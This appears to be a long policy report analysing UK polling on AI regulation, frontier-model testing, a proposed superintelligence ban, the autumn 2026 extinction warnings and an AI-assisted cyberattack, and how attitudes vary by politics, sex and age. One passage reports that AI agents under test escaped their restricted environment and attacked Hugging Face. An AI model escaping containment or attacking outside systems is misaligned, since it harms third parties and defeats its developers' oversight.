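Distrust does not seem to put people off regulation. The 80% and the 78% come from the same survey, so at least 58% of the public both distrust the government's ability to control AI and want AISI or something like it to have real powers. Brookings's review of British and American polls also found broad support for regulation and little faith in either governments or companies to carry it out alone. People may see an independent body as a way around ministers they don't trust, or they may just think it is the least bad option.

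### Is the government out of step?

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute described a "major misalignment between what the UK public want and what the government is offering". Parker adds the economic argument that ministers are slowing AI adoption by refusing to regulate. She writes that a study found most GPs saw the lack of oversight as a barrier to using AI, that police forces had hesitated to use new biometric tools without clear rules, and that major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from their policies.

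Her examples are a stronger argument for rules on how doctors and police forces use AI than for a law on frontier developers. Such a law might help a little, because a hospital can't inspect the model inside a product it buys, but a GP would still need to know who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

Campaigners also claim that the gap is growing. Parker writes that the public "have never wanted regulation more", and Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights present their 85% as the latest figure in a years-long rise, from 62% to 72% and then 89%. These figures can't show a trend because they come from different kinds of question. The 62% and 72% are the shares who ticked laws on a list of things that would make them more comfortable, the 89% is agreement with a statement about safety and speed, and the 85% is a choice between two options. Although the surveys are good evidence that support is high, they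 do little to show that it has risen.

Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. Lord Leong told the Lords that existing regulators enforced a proportionate framework, that Britain was working with other countries to avoid a patchwork of rules, and that any new law must not stifle innovation or make the country less competitive. The Tony Blair Institute took a similar position, arguing for better-resourced regulators instead of one large bill, as Hersey (2025) reported in September in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*.

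In September 2026 the government rejected a "kill switch" that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had proposed it as an amendment to a cyber security bill and called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. In its reply, reported by Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the country would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

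These objections are reasonable against a broad law or a purely British shutdown power, but much weaker against the narrow law that Labour promised. A duty to submit frontier models for testing would affect few companies, most of them American, and would hardly burden a British start-up. Starmer's plan to test and understand AI before regulating it also depended on AISI having models to test. The voluntary system the government relied on failed to provide a leading model when Anthropic kept it back.

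The polls also have weaknesses as a guide for ministers. "Even if this slows things down" describes a drawback only vaguely, and respondents might think of it as a problem for the companies. None of these surveys included a question on whether people would accept a law if it meant getting new models six months after Americans did, or losing some of them altogether.

The eleven-country survey shows that such details can matter. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Across the countries, support for strict regulation was highest when the job losses brought companies no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. The British were among the strongest supporters of regulation, but if support depends on who gains, it could also depend on what a frontier law would cost.

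Other evidence suggests that most people would still favour regulation even when there is a trade-off. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. On the four with the clearest results, including independent oversight, those who wanted regulation outnumbered the others by between three and seven to one. Views on sharing NHS data with technology companies were almost evenly divided, so respondents weren't automatically choosing the cautious answer.

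The other objection is that few people care much about AI risk or regulation. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights reply that supporters of regulation are more likely to vote than opponents. That may be partly because older people are more concerned about AI and more likely to vote, and it doesn't show that the issue changes how anyone votes. Its low priority among voters may have made the bill easy to put off, but this is a weak argument against passing one, because voters who rarely think about frontier AI are also unlikely to punish a government for regulating it.

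### The human rights committee's broader bill

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill. It found that existing law was not equipped for the risks and asked for a new system of statutory oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The committee had been working on the subject since well before the summer's cyberattacks, although the article linked its report to a surge of fear about extinction.

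Early in 2026 it took evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Holmes reports that all three said AI was changing faster than regulation could. They warned of biased algorithms and of gaps in oversight in areas such as policing and welfare. The equality commission had also worked with a frozen budget for more than a decade. This casts some doubt on the government's reliance on existing regulators.

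The committee's bill would be much broader than the one in Labour's manifesto. A law on frontier developers might do nothing about a council that uses a simple but biased algorithm to detect fraud, and a human rights law might not require anyone to test a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. General questions about regulating AI can't show which kind of law people would put first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys of particular uses suggest that many would support the committee's bill, because people's concerns about welfare decisions and false accusations are largely the ones the committee raised.

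### Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence

Six days before the committee's report, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets backbenchers propose legislation in a brief speech (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

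The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do rather than how intelligent it is. According to Mondaq, the ban would cover an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace or get around the human authorities responsible. Applying this test once such a system existed would be too late, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building one. Britain would then seek an international coalition to prohibit the technology everywhere.

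ControlAI's 60% is only a rough guide to support for the bill. A system that could prove any mathematical theorem but could not threaten the authorities might count as smarter than human and still be legal, while a system with ordinary abilities in most subjects and an exceptional ability to disable police and military networks could be illegal. Respondents who imagined either of these might have answered differently. The bill's restrictions on precursors could also affect companies that do not intend to build superintelligence.

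On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham, in a letter published by ControlAI, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. When ControlAI released its poll in February 2025, 16 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for laws on superintelligence. The campaign had gained support in Parliament, but its own polls, which stop in January 2025, can't show whether it had also gained public support. The September 2026 polls on a pause came from others and covered a different measure.

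Supporters reject the complaint that a British ban would be pointless. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argued that Britain should first ban superintelligence at home and then lead an international effort, as it had with the Bletchley summit and AISI. This plan depends on other countries following, above all the United States and China. The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach.

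The bill had little chance without the government's support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. MPs usually debate only the first few bills on the list on such Fridays, and an MP can postpone each of the others by shouting "Object" when its turn comes. Hansard's *Business without Debate* shows MPs doing this to a series of bills at an earlier sitting.

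MPs probably didn't debate Sobel's bill either. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would soon lead the debate. It could hardly have been the first, as the headline called it, if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence the previous Friday.

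## The warnings and cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the day Alex Sobel introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he saw as out-of-control development. By the end of November, a cyberattack had hit the department that pays pensions and benefits, and Burnham had warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point". Pollsters asked the British public about AI several times in September and October, but this was before the attack, so the results don't measure how people reacted to it.

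### From Hugging Face to the Manchester Compact

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents worked together, escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, in an article on a poll for *Politico*, described the attack as one reason for the alarm that followed in September. *Clubic*, a French technology site, reports that at the end of July more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI developers signed a letter calling for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems.

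Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that neither was acting responsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, names the BBC, the *Guardian* and CBS among the outlets that covered his warning. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. On 14 September Donald Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax.

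Burnham told the United Nations later that month that cooperation on AI would be "at the heart of the UK's G20 Presidency next year". King Charles spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) forced some of its services offline. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack. He added that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reuters reported his remarks in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times. His office, 10 Downing Street, was more cautious, writing in *We need to draw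 a line in the sand* that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools.

Burnham also cited a letter from AISI, which he had asked the institute to publish. AISI was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

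Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
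- AI is built for good purposes such as science and medicine, and kept away from bad actors

The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. Downing Street also said the Budget included another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

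These events involved different kinds of danger. At Hugging Face, AI agents did something their developer had not intended. The DWP attackers may have used AI only as a tool, while Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet. Someone alarmed by the DWP attack might want the government to protect its computers better, while someone alarmed by Hubinger's warning might want developers to stop. If pollsters ask only whether AI is dangerous, they can't tell these two people apart.

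### Public First's poll in the week of the warnings

Public First interviewed over 2,000 adults online in each of six countries, including the UK, for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The interviews began five days after Coxon resigned, and Trump made his remark about a hoax on the second day. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of Politico's article, gives the main British results:

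| Question | British result |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Nearly two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| Is AI good enough already, so that development should pause to reduce the risks, or should it continue for the sake of significant benefits? | 51% wanted a pause |
| Is it acceptable to fall behind other countries if that makes AI development safer and more responsible? | 53% said yes |

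The headline figure combines three answers, which from lowest to highest were "moderate", "significant" and "almost certainly". In France, according to Clubic, 27% chose moderate, 24% significant and 12% almost certain. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures as 26%, 20% and 17%. If British answers divided roughly the same way, somewhat more than a third of the public thought the risk was significant or worse.

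The scale may also have led some people to choose "moderate" when they thought the risk was lower. Irtafax (2026) describes the answers below "moderate" as a very low risk or none at all, and between 22% and 33% of respondents in each country chose one of these. Someone who thought the risk was low, but not *very* low, would have had no obvious answer. The words also weren't tied to numbers, so one person might call a 1% chance of extinction moderate because the stakes are so high, and another might use the word for a 30% chance.

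Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Hardly anyone in the AI industry is that pessimistic, and even Hubinger's warning was consistent with a nearly 90% chance that humanity would survive the decade. Some of these respondents were probably expressing strong alarm instead of making an estimate, like some of those who gave an asteroid a better than one in ten chance of wiping out humanity.

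For the same reason, the two-thirds can't be compared with the 24% in Public First's 2024 poll who saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction from superintelligence, or with the 75% who told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned about an eventual threat to humanity. The three figures don't show whether the risk seemed much greater to people in September 2026 than in 2024 or 2025.

The 51% of British respondents who wanted a pause were the largest share in any of the six countries, but France and the United States were both at 48%, and a 3-point gap could be due to chance. The British share who wanted to continue was between 31% and 40%, so support for a pause led by at least 11 points. However, choosing a pause also meant accepting that AI was already good enough, so someone who found chatbots unreliable but feared future AI might have hesitated.

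### Has Britain become more willing to fall behind?

The question on falling behind is the easiest to compare with an earlier British poll, because Public First offered a similar choice in spring 2024. The share choosing safety rose from 43% in 2024 to 53% in September 2026, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

The wording had changed in two ways, though, and both probably made safety more attractive. The 2026 question no longer named China, and many people would be less bothered about falling behind a country such as Canada. Respondents who opposed falling behind now also had to accept taking risks to keep up.

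Opinion probably moved towards caution, but the two polls can't show whether it moved by 2 points or 10. Public First could settle this cheaply by repeating the 2024 question word for word.

The 2026 result weakens one argument against regulation. When pollsters asked people to weigh safety against slower innovation, ministers could reply that voters would think differently if regulation meant national decline. In this poll, a narrow majority of Britons accepted even that. The French were much more divided, with 43% willing to fall behind and 40% not, so respondents weren't all just choosing the answer that sounded more responsible.

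### More regulation, a pause or a stop

Opinium's poll for LBC, a British radio station, came out in late September, the day after Burnham's UN speech. LBC doesn't give the sample size, the dates of the interviews or the exact questions, so its results deserve less weight than Public First's. It reports that:

- 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less
- 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place
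- 18% wanted to stop that development altogether
- almost one in four had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings

The second and third results add up to 55% who wanted development to halt at least temporarily. This is close to Public First's 51%, and because the two pollsters asked different questions, their similar results make it more likely that about half the public favoured a pause that month. Public First didn't offer a permanent stop as an option, so most people who wanted one presumably chose the pause.

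Opinium's separate options are useful because the people who want a halt disagree about what should follow it. About two-thirds of them would let development resume once there were "stronger safeguards", which could mean tests that developers could pass next month or a scientific breakthrough that might take decades. Politicians who cite the 37% in favour of a pause should say which they mean.

Some of the 60% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in ControlAI's January 2025 poll would probably have preferred a pause if they had been able to choose one. A ban was the only restriction on offer in that poll. When Opinium offered a pause as well, twice as many people chose it as chose a stop (18%). The two polls were about different things, though, since today's most powerful systems aren't necessarily smarter than humans.

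There is little sign that the group who want to stop AI completely has grown. In spring 2024, 17% told Public First they wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, an even broader measure than the one 18% chose in Opinium's poll. The warnings may have led people who were already uneasy to support a pause without creating many outright opponents of AI.

Demand for regulation was already high before the autumn. In Opinium's April survey for King's College London, 66% chose close regulation even if it slowed innovation. The September figure of 69% came from a question that mentioned no drawback, so it isn't evidence of an increase. Only 6% wanted less regulation. Few policies attract so little opposition, although the poll can't show whether that was any different before the warnings.

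On 10 September YouGov also asked the public a new question, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), which ends by asking whether this is a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". People could call extinction realistic without thinking it at all likely, so the answers are not comparable with YouGov's rankings of the causes of extinction or its 2025 question on concern. Eight days later YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, whose title is consistent with the direction of the other evidence.

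*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that about three in five people in Britain had an unfavourable view of the companies. Yet in Public First's poll, people in all six countries tended to believe that AI workers who warned of extinction were sincere rather than just promoting their products. In France, for example, 49% thought they were sincere and 25% thought it was marketing. The public seems to distinguish between a company and the employees who criticise it, which may be partly why Coxon and Hubinger had more effect than a corporate statement would have.

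### Are people using AI less?

Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the debate was changing people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. If a quarter of adults had really cut back on a useful technology because of the warnings, that would be strong evidence that they were seriously concerned. The vast majority of this group said they were using AI less rather than not at all, so probably no more than about one adult in twenty had given it up.

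Many people were already limiting their use of AI before September. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of the 2,055 UK adults Deltapoll surveyed in June deliberately limited how much they used it. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Because people often misjudge why their habits have changed, some of Opinium's respondents had probably been limiting their use for months and gave the warnings as the reason when the pollster suggested it.

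In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half the public still used AI every week, and concluded that worries about privacy and trust didn't seem to be stopping regular use. This is consistent with Opinium's result, since someone who cuts back from twenty chatbot questions a week to five is still a weekly user. But it limits how large the effect can have been, because a widespread boycott would have left far fewer weekly users.

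Use has probably grown over the longer term. When Ipsos surveyed adults for the Tony Blair Institute in June 2025, nearly half hadn't used generative AI in the previous year. YouGov's question may have covered more kinds of AI, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, some people may have cut back in September while many others carried on or started.

In April, 48% of the public said they would rather avoid AI, but only 26% said they wouldn't use it in future, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*. At least 22% would therefore prefer to avoid AI but haven't ruled out using it. Some may have little choice, since 70% in the June survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. Employers can require staff to use it, and search engines and phones include it whether users want it or not.

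People who fear AI may still use it because one person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Continued use may therefore be weak evidence that their fear of catastrophe is insincere. SmarterArticles treats this gap between fear and behaviour as a puzzle, citing an American survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of chatbot users found the tools helpful. Individuals can do more about privacy, since they protect their medical history by not typing it into a chatbot. That may be why privacy was the leading reason for limiting AI use in June.

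Measuring how much the warnings changed people's behaviour would require usage records, or answers to the same question from before and after September. Without either, the most reasonable reading of Opinium's figure is that nearly a quarter of people wanted to express disapproval and that some of them had also cut back their use of AI.

### AI among the country's most important issues

Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he became prime minister in July. He may have meant its prominence in his own work. The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's press round-up *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, describes AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. By the end of November he had received AISI's letter and was speaking to the heads of AI companies, which would make the subject seem more important to him.

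Before the autumn, AI was a low priority for the public. It was not among the leading issues in Ipsos's unprompted index in April or July. When the ONS showed people a list of issues in June, they most often selected the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%).

AI ranks much higher when people think about the future. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the UK, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. The figure combines Britain with countries as different as Nigeria, Japan and Brazil, so it is weak evidence of British opinion. But it suggests that many people who wouldn't call AI the most important issue today expect it to become a top concern.

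The Ipsos index is the natural way to test Burnham's claim. A rise in the share who named AI from, say, 3% in July to 12% in December would be much too large to be due to chance.

However, Ipsos might not record concern about the DWP attack under AI. A pensioner who couldn't reach the department might answer "benefits", "cyberattacks" or "the government" when asked what mattered most. Concern about AI could then affect politics more than the AI category suggests. In June, 63% of those surveyed by the ONS had already listed a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime among the negative impacts of AI.

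### How the guardrails compare with the polls

Burnham's second and third guardrails, openness about the risks and independent checks on developers, resemble measures that large majorities had supported in earlier polls. ControlAI had also found support for a global watchdog, which gives him good grounds for seeking an international agreement.

He proposed less compulsion than the public had asked for. 10 Downing Street said he was asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's expertise. His statement didn't include a British law requiring developers to hand over their models, although 82% had supported compulsory testing in two earlier polls. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he promised to pass, covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which could limit the damage from AI-assisted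 attacks but wouldn't control the development of AI.

The guardrails don't include a pause, which about half the public had wanted in September. This is easier to defend than the lack of a testing law, since Britain can't order American companies to stop training models. But Burnham could have asked other governments to consider a pause and did not. An agreement among the G20 would include the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. The guardrails are worded loosely enough that people who favoured a pause could be satisfied, if the first one turns out to mean that developers must hold back any system they can't control, or could regard the whole compact as too weak.

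The order of events suggests that the attack and the letter did more than the polls to change Burnham's position. In September, the month of the Public First and Opinium results, his government rejected both a "kill switch" and Sobel's bill. Tom Ough, a journalist quoted by The Week, wrote that it had taken the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Public concern probably made it easier for him to act once he had decided to. Another commentator in the same round-up thought Downing Street felt it needed to show it had a grip on the issue, which would make little sense if voters didn't care.

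### Will the concern last?

Some of the concern had been building long before Coxon resigned. In Deltapoll's surveys, the share of UK adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier figure comes from the CDEI's survey of 1,090 people, which Deltapoll carried out that month, a 4-point change is only just larger than chance would produce. Answers to the ONS's question on whether AI would benefit people moved in the same direction. The share of adults worried about employment also rose 13 points in a year, to 54% in summer 2026, and a third of adults thought AI could put their own job at risk, according to Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

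This slower change is likely to continue, because it doesn't depend on one week's news. The sudden alarm of September is harder to judge. Public First interviewed people when warnings of extinction were being widely reported, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that even a few headlines can make people more concerned about catastrophe. Some of the two-thirds who saw at least a moderate risk would probably have rated it lower in a month with fewer such warnings in the news.

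The obvious precedent is the extinction statement of 2023, which also had wide publicity and well-known supporters. Yet the things people told YouGov they associated with AI hardly changed between May and November that year. The fear of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine is a precedent for concern that lasts. The share of people who named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction jumped after the invasion, and two-thirds of the increase remained more than a year later, though the war was still going on. If the AI-assisted attacks continue, concern about AI may last in the same way.

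Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group, expects the fear to fade. He told Politico that the results fit the classic pattern of a technology panic, with "few negative effects today, a lot of fear about the future". In every country except Spain, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI, and he thinks they will worry less once they have felt its benefits.

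His argument has two problems. First, familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people about the most powerful systems. In the same poll, only 5% of French people aged 18 to 24 never used AI, but 55% of that age group wanted a pause, more than in any other. King's College London found a similar pattern in Britain, where Generation Z was more likely than older groups to use AI regularly but still thought it had more risks than benefits. Second, the claim that AI has had few negative effects had already weakened by the end of November. If the investigation confirms that AI helped to shut down DWP services, people will have a real example to think of when pollsters ask about the danger.

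The government is also likely to keep the subject in the news. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack. This advice is far more personal than a scientist's estimate of the risk of extinction, and Narayan is well regarded in the technology industry. A national plan for cyber defence was due a week later, and preparations for the G20 will continue until November 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

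Concern about AI will probably stay above its early 2026 level, but support for a pause may fall if months go by without another incident. People who feel less threatened may decide that ordinary regulation is enough. The DWP attack could also lead people to see AI mainly as a tool for criminals, in which case they may press ministers more to protect public services and less to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI.

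## Differences by party, class, age, sex and education

The fullest study of how political views relate to British attitudes to AI is the chapter by Sippy and colleagues in the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025. They analysed a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024. Their results concern particular uses of AI, not the pause in AI development that about half the British public wanted in September 2026.

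### Political values

NatCen asks everyone on its panel how far they agree with each of a standard set of statements, and combines the answers into two scores. The left–right statements cover economic questions, such as whether the government should redistribute income to the less well off. The libertarian–authoritarian statements cover questions of order and tradition, such as whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. The scores are separate, so a person can be both left-wing and authoritarian.

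Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. Each group had just under 1,100 people. The labels are relative, so some people in the "right-wing" third may hold fairly moderate views. The table gives each group's average net benefit score (benefit minus concern).

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
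|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| General-purpose LLMs | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
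| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Left and right differ most over the use of AI in deciding welfare eligibility and in police facial recognition. People on the right think the benefits of using AI to assess welfare claims slightly outweigh the concerns, while people on the left think the concerns far outweigh the benefits. The two sides are about equally keen on AI for cancer detection and equally hostile to driverless cars.

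People may disagree politically about AI systems that judge individuals and can refuse them something or get them arrested. This may explain the differences better than Sippy and colleagues' suggestion that public services may divide people more than consumer products do. In their own results, cancer detection hardly divides people even though it is mostly a matter for the NHS, while loan assessment, a private business, divides left from right by half a point.

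People on the left and right differ more in their concerns about AI than in the benefits they see. Mental health chatbots were seen as beneficial by 36% on the left and 35% on the right, but 68% on the left and 59% on the right were concerned about them. On facial recognition, 63% on the left and 45% on the right worried about false accusations. On welfare, 23% on the left and 8% on the right worried about discrimination. People on the left were also more worried about job losses for every use where the survey offered that answer.

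People who scored as libertarian on a scale of views about order and tradition were less hostile than authoritarians to driverless cars and robotic care assistants. Sippy and colleagues think libertarians may welcome these technologies for increasing choice and competition, though the scale doesn't measure views on markets. Libertarians also tend to be younger and better educated, which could explain their answers. When Sippy and colleagues allowed for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills, the difference on driverless cars remained but the one on care assistants disappeared.

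Most of the other political differences also remained after these controls, though they were generally small. The same analysis suggests that views on police facial recognition are more closely related to people's views on authority than to their views on economics. A one-unit move towards the authoritarian end of the scale was associated with a rise of 0.52 in the net benefit score, compared with 0.18 for a one-unit move to the right.

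Even so, politics and the other characteristics together accounted for just 16% of the variation in views on facial recognition, 9% on welfare eligibility and 1% on mental health chatbots. Two people of the same age, income and politics can easily disagree about AI. NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the chapter, overstates the link when it describes attitudes to AI as "strongly influenced" by political values.

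People across the political range gave similar answers on regulation. About seven in ten said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI: 76% on the left, 70% on the right, 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. The chapter's summary describes support as "equally high" on the left and right, but the 6-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce between groups of this size. Libertarians and authoritarians differed by 10 points.

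American studies that Sippy and colleagues cite found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. The pattern is almost reversed in Britain, where the right is less worried about AI than the left but still mostly wants laws to regulate it.

### Is AI a party issue?

These scales measure values, and people with similar values can vote for different parties. The clearest party split comes from the poll on taxing work done by AI, in which YouGov broke down the answers by vote at the last election:

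| Vote at the last election | Support a tax on AI | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green | 55–58% | – |
| Conservative | 38% | 27% |
| Reform UK | 34% | 31% |
| All adults | 47% | 20% |

The gap between Reform voters and voters for the three parties on the left is at least 21 points. Even if only 200 Reform voters answered, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 3-point lead for a tax among Reform voters could be due to chance, so they are best described as evenly split.

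Support for an AI tax is a poor measure of whether AI itself divides the parties, because voters on the left and right already disagree about taxing business. Conservative and Labour voters gave nearly the same answer when YouGov asked in November 2023 whether governments could regulate AI effectively. King's College London weighted its April 2026 sample by past vote but did not report a party breakdown for its question on close regulation.

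The parties have not taken clearly opposing positions on frontier AI either. Both Conservative and Labour governments have relied on existing regulators and AISI, and politicians from several parties have pressed for more regulation. The disagreement has mostly been between governments and backbenchers.

British opinion on AI regulation doesn't yet divide much by party, but opinion on who should pay when AI replaces workers does. Regulation may become a party issue too. Sippy and colleagues expected technology regulation, including the Online Safety Act, to become more politically important. Later in July 2025, Reform UK promised to repeal that act, which makes websites protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Reform could come to oppose a frontier AI law on similar grounds.

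Many voters might then follow their party. On the AI tax, 35% each of Conservative and Reform voters took neither side. People without a firm opinion are the most likely to adopt one from politicians they trust. Reform's support has grown much since the 2024 election, so the people who voted for it then may not represent its supporters now.

### Women and men

The difference between the sexes is one of the most consistent in British polling on AI. King's College London asked people whether they agreed with three statements:

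| Statement | Women agree | Women disagree | Men agree | Men disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 18% | 44% | 30% | 35% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 23% | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| AI will improve my life | 22% | 41% | 32% | 34% |

Men are divided rather than enthusiastic. Only on AI's effect on the UK did more of them agree than disagree.

Differences in age or education don't explain the gap between men and women. DSIT tested this with the 2024 tracker, using a model that also allowed for region, social class, ethnicity and whether people said they could explain AI. Women's odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 0.60 times those of similar men. If half of a group of men expected a positive effect, about 38% of similar women would. The odds ratio was 0.69 for a positive effect on them personally and 0.71 for a positive effect on job opportunities.

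The gap between men and women also exists among university students, who are mostly close in age. At King's, 52% of male students and 39% of female students thought AI was positive for humanity, and 58% of men and 38% of women thought it was positive for the UK.

Women use chatbots less than men, according to DSIT, and having less experience of them might partly explain why women are more negative. It seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because many young women evidently use AI regularly and dislike what they think it is doing to them. Only about one student in twenty doesn't use AI tools, yet 46% of female students said AI was making their own ability to think worse, while 26% said it was making it better. Among male students, 28% said worse and 41% said better.

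Women seem about as likely as men to think their own jobs are exposed to AI. Among workers, 39% of women and 41% of men said AI could do at least some of their work as well as they could.

Women may instead be thinking of different effects of AI than men are. After its poll on the AI tax, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask respondents how they expected AI to affect the country. Women were more likely to mention education and social relationships, and men were more likely to mention economic inequality and welfare. The analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't show how large these differences were. The pattern fits a finding from King's about parents of children under 30. Among mothers, 56% were worried about AI's effect on their child's career and 9% were excited, compared with 43% and 22% of fathers.

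### Age

Younger people say they know more about AI. In DSIT's 2024 tracker, 29% of those aged 18 to 34 said they could explain it in detail, compared with 15% of those aged 35 to 54 and 7% of those aged 55 or over. Younger people were also more likely to use chatbots every month.

Younger people are also more optimistic about AI. DSIT calculated that each extra ten years of age multiplied the odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society by 0.90 and the odds of expecting to benefit personally by 0.84. If half of a group of 25-year-olds expected to benefit personally, only about a third of otherwise similar 65-year-olds would. The share expecting a positive effect on society would fall less, from half to about 40%. A single survey can't show whether people become more pessimistic about AI as they get older or whether today's older generation will always be more sceptical.

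Older people are positive about some uses of AI. Among those aged 55 or over, 56% expected AI to be good for healthcare, slightly more than the 52% of all adults. With income, education and politics held constant, Sippy and colleagues found that this age group was more favourable than people under 35 to cancer detection and police facial recognition, but less favourable to LLMs and robotic care assistants. Older people may favour AI cancer detection because they are more likely to need scans, and few of them would want a robot instead of a human carer.

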